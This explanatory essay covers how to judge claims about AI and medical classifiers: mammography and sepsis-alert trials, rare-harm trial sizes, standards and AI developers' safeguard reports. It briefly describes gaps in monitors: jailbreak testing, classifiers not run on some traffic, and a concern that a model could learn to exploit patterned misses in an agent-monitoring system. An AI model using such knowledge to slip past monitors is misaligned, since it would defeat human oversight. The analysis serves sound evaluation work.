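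This count includes some cancers that no radiologist could have seen. Radiologists in a Swiss programme re-examined the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37 (31%), according to Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Some of the other 82 cancers had probably grown since the scan. The count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that both the screening and the follow-up missed. A longer follow-up would catch more of these but also include more new cancers.

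MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was at least nearly as good as standard reading. The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the standard-reading arm, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval corresponds to 18% more interval cancers, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion.

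The result is also compatible with no difference. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore overstates the result by reporting that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. If the true reduction were 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Doctors found 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the other, counting both screening and follow-up. Random assignment should have given the arms about equal numbers of cancers, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The most likely explanation is that AI helped find cancers that would not otherwise have been found within two years.

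Some of those cancers would have become dangerous, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm. Finding and treating these is called overdiagnosis, and it raises measured sensitivity just as a useful early diagnosis does.

The types of cancer found give some reassurance. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade kind. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That seems somewhat too confident, because 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive. Later screening rounds could help settle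 the question. If the total in the standard-screening group catches up, AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, and if it never does, much of the difference was overdiagnosis.

MASAI also used one reading centre, one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists, and it did not measure deaths. The software has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version with a newer one on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. These results are encouraging, but a comparison on past scans can't measure how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

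### Did sepsis alerts change outcomes?

A sepsis alert helps only if it arrives before staff would have acted anyway and leads them to give better treatment. The first version of Epic's model often didn't alert staff in time. Many studies of other alerts don't test whether the alerts lead to better treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened to patients in practice.

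*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest randomised trial covered here, SCREEN, which ran at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Its alert used a simple rule instead of machine learning, and fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, all 45 wards started with the alert running silently, and five more wards switched to visible alerts every two months. The silent alerts let the researchers compare flagged patients with and without a visible warning.

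According to Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial, 3.2% of 29,442 patients died in hospital within 90 days when alerts were visible, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 when they were silent. But after adjustment for time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%).

A stepped-wedge trial needs such an adjustment, and this one ran during the covid pandemic. Patients with covid made up 11.8% of admissions in the alert group and 5.2% in the comparison group. The adjusted result may well be closer to the truth than the raw one, but the whole benefit depends on a statistical model having correctly removed the effects of a very unusual period. The adjusted result is therefore weaker evidence than a difference visible in the raw figures would be.

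Staff treated patients differently when alerts were visible. Among flagged patients, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% when alerts were silent. Some outcomes were worse with visible alerts, even after adjustment. The odds were 24% higher for an emergency resuscitation call, 20% higher for starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and 30% higher for a *C. difficile* gut infection. Extra antibiotics could explain the increase in infections. A study that measured only how quickly staff responded would have missed these possible harms.

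Machine learning does not guarantee a better result. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a stepped-wedge trial of alerts in four children's emergency departments. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, about 39% of children received timely treatment whether or not staff could see the alerts. The medical podcast PACUPod gives a 95% interval of 0.61 to 1.88 for the adjusted odds ratio, so the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

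A Thai trial had better results on speed. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the trial's alert, also based on machine learning, raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

The most favourable results for survival come from weaker designs. TREWS, a machine-learning alert, monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals, and its developers linked it to lower mortality, but they did not randomise the patients. Staff may respond fastest to patients whose sepsis is easiest to recognise and treat, and these patients might have done better anyway. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but pooling does not remove any bias that the studies share.

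There is fairly good evidence that some alerts speed up treatment, and weaker evidence that they save lives. Alerts for other conditions may work better. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a randomised trial of 15,965 patients, tested warnings to doctors about patients at high risk of dying and met its main goal.

### Alert fatigue and rare targets

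Alert fatigue means people respond less to alerts after seeing many false ones. *When Fever Hides Fire* describes a model for severe sepsis in children. The model had an AUC of 0.990 but a precision of only 6.3%, so staff would see about 15 false alerts for each correct one.

In SCREEN, nurses and doctors were supposed to acknowledge every visible alert, but nurses did so for only 73% of flagged patients and doctors for 72%. Alert fatigue may be one reason, though staff may also have been busy or already treating the patient. Fatigue can build up over months, so a short trial may make an alert look more useful than it will be later. Overreliance can also grow with time. In an earlier report on MASAI, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on AI once they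 believe it is safe.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each target is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. A common explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. If reviewers in the running example recognise only 70% of the 95 harmful inputs among the flags, the classifier and reviewers together catch about 67 of the 100. A test in which half the inputs are harmful could easily fail to reveal this problem, because reviewers would be more alert.

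Lång and colleagues hoped to use this tendency in MASAI by showing radiologists the risk scores. In the first 40,000 or so women in the AI arm, radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 scans with a score of 10, but in only about one in 5,000 with a score from 1 to 7. A radiologist who knows this should be more willing to call back a woman with a score of 10 and less willing to call back one with a low score. The disadvantage is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who expects to find nothing. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the single reading together against standard reading, so it can't show how much each contributed.

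### How large a trial of a rare harm must be

Suppose a harm affects one person in 10,000, and a classifier would halve that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the trial needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ is the rate without the classifier and p₂ the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00005, n is about 471,000, or 942,000 people in total. Even this huge trial would expect only about 47 events in one arm and 24 in the other.

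| Rate without the classifier | Reduction | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 940,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 7.1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% | 940 million |

Randomising hospitals rather than individual patients makes the trial larger still. With 1,000 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01 between patients in the same hospital, a simple cluster trial needs about 11 times as many people, or more than ten million for the second row of the table.

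A chat service with a million inputs a day could run a trial and learn within days whether a classifier reduces the number of harmful answers. The most important harm is what users do with those answers, and that is harder to measure. If one input in 10,000 were harmful and one in 1,000 of those led to an injury, injuries would follow only one input in ten million, and the service would rarely hear about them.

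For the most serious harms, the operator would also have to leave half the users without a safeguard that it believes works. A determined attacker could undermine the comparison by opening accounts until one was assigned to the unprotected arm. If a catastrophe has never happened, a trial of practical size is unlikely to show that a classifier prevents it.

### Substitutes for a full trial

Researchers can measure a surrogate outcome, which is more common than the real outcome and comes earlier. Time to antibiotics is a surrogate for surviving sepsis, and interval cancers are a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. But a surrogate can improve when the real outcome does not. Lång and colleagues cite an older kind of computer-aided mammography that would have looked successful if judged only by the number of cancers found. Detection of in situ cancers rose 34% after it was introduced, though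 chance could explain the rise. There was no matching rise in invasive cancers, and false positives increased.

Planted cases can test the reviewers as well as the classifier. An operator can put known harmful inputs into the live queue, show the classifier's flags to a random subset of reviewers, and count how many of the planted inputs each group catches. This needs far fewer inputs than a trial that waits for real cases, but it has the usual limits of planted examples. Planting many cases also makes harmful inputs more common, which can make reviewers more attentive than usual.

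If an operator can't randomise, it can introduce the classifier in stages and compare the sites that have it with similar sites that don't. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, includes a study that did this for a tool that predicts falls in hospital, using matched nursing units and following trends before and after the tool was introduced. This method accounts for changes that affect all units equally, such as a new national guideline, but the comparison is still biased if managers first give the tool to their best-run units, or to those where falls are already becoming less common.

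Researchers can also compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be much alike, except that staff receive an alert for the first. The same review describes a study that used this method on an alert for patients who were getting worse. At the threshold, the alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in the need to escalate care. That is good evidence if nobody manipulated the scores, but it applies only to patients near the threshold. Patients with very high scores may benefit more, or may be so obviously ill that staff learn nothing new from the alert.

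Researchers can also run a randomised trial only on people with high scores, as in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. That trial invited women with a normal mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%, then randomly offered some of them an MRI scan. In the one-in-10,000 example, suppose the highest-scoring 1% of people account for half the harm. The rate in that group is one in 200, and a trial of an intervention that halves it needs about 19,000 people instead of 942,000. Researchers still have to score about 1.9 million people to find those 19,000, and the trial can't show what happens to people the classifier wrongly scores low.

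## What published standards require, and how to judge a claim

A trial large enough to show that a classifier prevents a rare harm is seldom practical, so operators usually have to rely on weaker evidence. Published standards offer them limited help, because most list what developers should report and hardly any set a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate.

### Medicine

Medicine has the most detailed guidance, with a separate document for each kind of study:

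- **TRIPOD+AI** (2024) covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. Its 27 items include where the data came from, how the researchers defined the outcome, and how well the model performed.
- **PROBAST+AI** (2025) helps readers judge the risk of bias in such studies. A study can report everything on the TRIPOD+AI list and still have a biased design.
- **STARD-AI** (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers should set out the test's results against the reference standard, which gives readers the four outcomes and not just a summary score.
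- **DECIDE-AI** (2022) covers the first small evaluations with real patients, including how staff used the software's advice.
- **CONSORT-AI** (2020) adds 14 items to the general guideline for reporting randomised trials, such as the software version and an analysis of its errors. It applies to trials like MASAI.

None of these standards is law, though many journals expect authors to follow them, and none sets a pass mark. DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI cover prospective studies but don't require anyone to run one.

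Regulators can impose stricter conditions. The FDA must authorise many kinds of diagnostic software before companies can sell them in the United States. Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" for updates to the software. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan describes the intended changes, the tests and acceptance criteria for each, and the risks. The maker can then release an update without a new application if the update is in the plan and passes its tests.

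The guidance is advisory, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan may need a new application. The FDA sets no general accuracy figure because the maker proposes limits for each device. It also doesn't always require prospective evidence, and has authorised many AI devices based on past records.

### DNA synthesis

ISO 20688-2, an international standard from 2024, covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes, including screening for dangerous sequences. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a contract or a law requires it. The standard sets no minimum detection rate for screening software.

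The US government's screening framework, issued in April 2024 and revised that September, required recipients of federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Suppliers were to check stretches of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) at first and 50 from October 2026. These lengths determine which orders the screening software has to examine, but the framework sets no limit on how many dangerous orders the software may miss.

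In May 2025, an executive order called for a revised or replacement framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. A supplier that claims to comply with "the US framework" should therefore say which version it means and whether that version is still in force.

### AI

Developers of advanced AI mostly write their own rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026, the first under version 3 of its safety policy, describes how the company protects its more capable models against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The protections include classifiers, which Anthropic tests through bug bounties and other red-teaming. The company also vets users it exempts from the classifiers. It expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

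The company can also change its policy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's objection that version 3 of the policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

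Some laws now back these promises. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide much of its content. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and reduce serious risks. Providers can use the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, make their safeguards robust to attacks such as jailbreaks, and monitor their models after release.

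NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends measuring a system's performance under conditions similar to those in which it will be used. Testing on a random split of old data often doesn't meet this recommendation.

| | Does it bind? | Does it set a number? | Does it require prospective evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI, STARD-AI | Only through journals | No | No |
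| DECIDE-AI, CONSORT-AI | Only through journals | No | No, but they cover prospective studies |
| FDA change plans | Yes, once authorised | The maker proposes limits for each device | Not always |
| ISO 20688-2 | Only through a contract or law | No detection rate | No |
| US screening framework (2024) | As a condition of federal funding, with a replacement ordered in 2025 | Sequence length only | No |
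| Developers' own frameworks | California requires the largest developers to follow theirs | No common minimum | No common rule |
| EU code of practice | No, but the duties behind it do | Providers set their own criteria | Monitoring after release |
| NIST framework | No | No | No, but tests should resemble use |

This may change. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), six large companies have pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed that government agencies or licensed organisations test advanced models and that regulators have the power to block releases. Even a law of this kind would need to specify how to test a classifier, or developers could satisfy it with a held-out score.

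### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests of whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely. The company acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built.

Ryan lists three priorities in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*: defining what the test should measure before running it, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. Anthropic also advises developers to test long conversations and to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Refusal rates alone can mislead, because a model that refused every message about suicide would score well on a refusal test while failing to direct anyone in danger to help.

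The advice concerns models, but most of it applies to classifiers too. A classifier's developers need a definition of harm, a reference standard, confidence intervals, and a false positive rate alongside recall. They could follow all three priorities and still rely entirely on a held-out test, so the advice does more to improve the quality of a score than to establish how well the score predicts performance in use.

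The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing the whole system as well as the model inside it, much as Cunningham and colleagues do for classifiers.

### How developers report their results

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse just after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. The reference standard matters here because these detection rates depend on which conversations the stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful.

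The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so in the FDA's terminology it is positive percent agreement, not recall. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment caught 78% of those but only 30% of the rest, self-assessment's recall would be about 68%. Its recall could also be higher, since Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

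The precision of self-assessment depends on the base rate. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag about 780 of them and 9,990 others, so about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. That may be acceptable, because the flags lead to further investigation and don't block anyone.

Outside critics have found larger problems in Anthropic's August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the disclosures but questions the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The system's second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true positives. As in a multi-stage legal search, a good first stage can't make up for true positives lost later. thezvi worries most about misses that follow a pattern, because a model could learn to exploit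 the pattern.

A classifier also catches nothing in traffic it isn't run on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so nobody could find the exchanges the classifiers would have flagged without going back to the transcripts.

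Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, though that depends on how many of the harmful messages Sonnet 5 caught, and less reassuring about the safeguard, because even perfect recall on a held-out test would not have revealed the gap.

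Another complaint is that developers don't explain what result would have changed their decision. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi similarly asks what higher score would have crossed Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk. Both discuss tests of what models can do, but the same question applies to safeguards. A reported recall of 97% is hard to interpret if the developer would also have released the model at 90%.

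Outside review is limited by what the reviewers can access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They explain that they worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could assess only the evidence Anthropic had put in it. Anthropic could also veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and they kept all their conclusions.

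Companies also judge whether they have met some of their own targets. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Comparing the system with bounties is more informative than only counting the jailbreaks it finds. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and a weak group of bounty participants would make the target easier to reach.

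### Whether to release first or test first

Developers disagree about whether to release a model with a broad block and refine the block during use, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, or to wait for evidence from prospective testing before releasing it.

The best argument for releasing first with a broad block is that a classifier can recognise that a message is about biology more easily than it can decide whether the biology is dangerous. Suppose 2% of the inputs in the running example are about biology, including all 100 harmful ones. A classifier that recognised the whole subject would stop all 100, but it would also block 19,900 benign inputs. The developer would hear about those mistakes because the affected users would complain. Everyone who never asks about biology could use the model, and the developer would collect real inputs that no test set contains.

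One reason to wait is that developers usually don't see misses. People complain about false positives every day, but an attacker who gets through won't report it. A developer who refines a block in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it, and may learn about a serious miss only after it has caused harm. Epic's sepsis model had been on the market for about three years before the Michigan evaluation showed how many cases it missed.

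Waiting also has drawbacks, but companies can tolerate some delay. Mathur reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, although no incident had forced the delay.

However, delaying release cannot provide all the evidence. A silent run provides little evidence about recall and none about how attackers will adapt, and a developer who required evidence from real attacks before release would never release anything.

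The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much prospective testing can be done before the new model is released. The developer can run the new classifier silently on traffic to an existing model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while red-teamers attack the new system. Neither test covers the different users a more capable model may attract or the attacks people invent after launch. A broad block is a reasonable precaution against both, if red-teamers have already tested whether disguised requests get past it.

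Narrowing the block after launch deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because each narrower version is a new classifier that lets through inputs the old one stopped. Developers could follow the FDA's approach and write down before launch which subjects they may unblock, how they will test each change, and what recall the new version must reach. That would also answer the complaint that nobody knows what result would have changed the decision.

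### When a held-out test is enough

A held-out test may be enough without prospective testing if the inputs are stable, errors do little harm and a person reviews the flagged inputs.

When a law firm uses a classifier to find relevant documents in a closed archive, all the inputs already exist, and nobody can rewrite them to avoid detection. A random sample of the archive, kept out of training, represents the documents the classifier will sort, so waiting for new ones would add nothing. The firm still needs reliable labels and enough relevant documents in the sample to measure recall.

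Reviewing flags reduces the harm from false positives but not from misses. The condition that errors do little harm must therefore be met separately for misses, which may be minor or may be caught by another safeguard. Anthropic's self-assessment meets part of this test. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the self-assessment only flags conversations for investigation, while other safeguards block requests in real time. But its inputs are not stable, because people who misuse Claude can change their methods.

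Held-out tests are also useful for choosing between versions, even when their absolute scores are wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models behaved better in real use than in comparable tests, but models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in use. That study looked at models' behaviour rather than at classifiers, and the Android malware studies showed that classifiers' rankings can change when the inputs do. Still, a developer with ten candidate classifiers can reasonably use a good held-out test to decide which two to run silently.

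### Appraising a claim of 99.5% accuracy

Suppose a developer announces that its classifier is "99.5% accurate on 10,000 held-out prompts, half of them harmful". In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking of any AI safety evaluation what it measured and what claims that supports. Applied to this announcement, those two questions lead to eight more specific ones.

1. **What counted as harmful, and who labelled the prompts?** The classifier disagreed with the labels on 50 prompts. If 1% of the labels are wrong, that is 100 prompts, so the classifier must have agreed with at least 50 wrong labels. It may have learned the labellers' mistakes. If independent experts checked the labels, the score is better evidence about harm itself.

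2. **How do the 50 errors divide into misses and false flags?** The announcement doesn't say, and the answer matters a great deal when harm is rare. The last column of this table assumes that one input in 10,000 is harmful:

| Errors in the test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false flags | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 25 misses, 25 false flags | 99.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
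| 45 misses, 5 false flags | 99.1% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 50 misses | 99.0% | 0 in 5,000 | At least 14% |

The 14% uses the rule of three, since no false flags in 5,000 benign prompts is still compatible with a rate of 0.06%.

3. **How rare is harm in use, and what happens to a flagged input?** With errors split evenly, a service with a million inputs a day would get about 5,100 flags. At a minute each, reviewers would need 85 hours a day. If the service blocked the inputs instead, it would turn away about 5,000 innocent requests. If one input in 100 were harmful, precision would be about 67%, and the same classifier might be acceptable for either purpose.

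4. **How did the developer separate the test prompts from the training prompts?** After a random split, the score covers only more prompts of the same kinds, and Fomin's probes did much worse on prompts from new sources. If the developer held out whole sources and later dates, the claim can extend to new sources and dates like those. Near-duplicates would also reduce the number of independent prompts in the test.

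5. **Where did the benign prompts come from?** If they were simple everyday questions, the false positive rate could be much higher on medical or security work. A silent run would largely settle this.

6. **Did the developer fix the classifier and threshold before the test?** Choosing one threshold on the test data would probably inflate this score only a little, since there are 5,000 prompts of each kind. Repeatedly revising the classifier after looking at the results could inflate it much more, and would call for a new test set.

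7. **Has anyone tried to get past it?** If not, the recall applies only to people who aren't trying to avoid detection. If so, the developer should report the testers' skills, pay, hours and successes separately, because no accuracy figure can summarise them.

8. **Does the classifier see all the traffic?** If 5% of harmful inputs arrive by a route without the classifier, a recall of 99.5% on the rest becomes about 94.5% overall.

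If the developer answers none of these questions, the evidence supports at most this claim: "On 10,000 test prompts, half of them labelled harmful, the classifier agreed with the labels 99.5% of the time. It caught at least 99% of the prompts labelled harmful and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the others." If the prompts are independent, the 95% Wilson interval for accuracy on more prompts from the same mixture is 99.3% to 99.6%.
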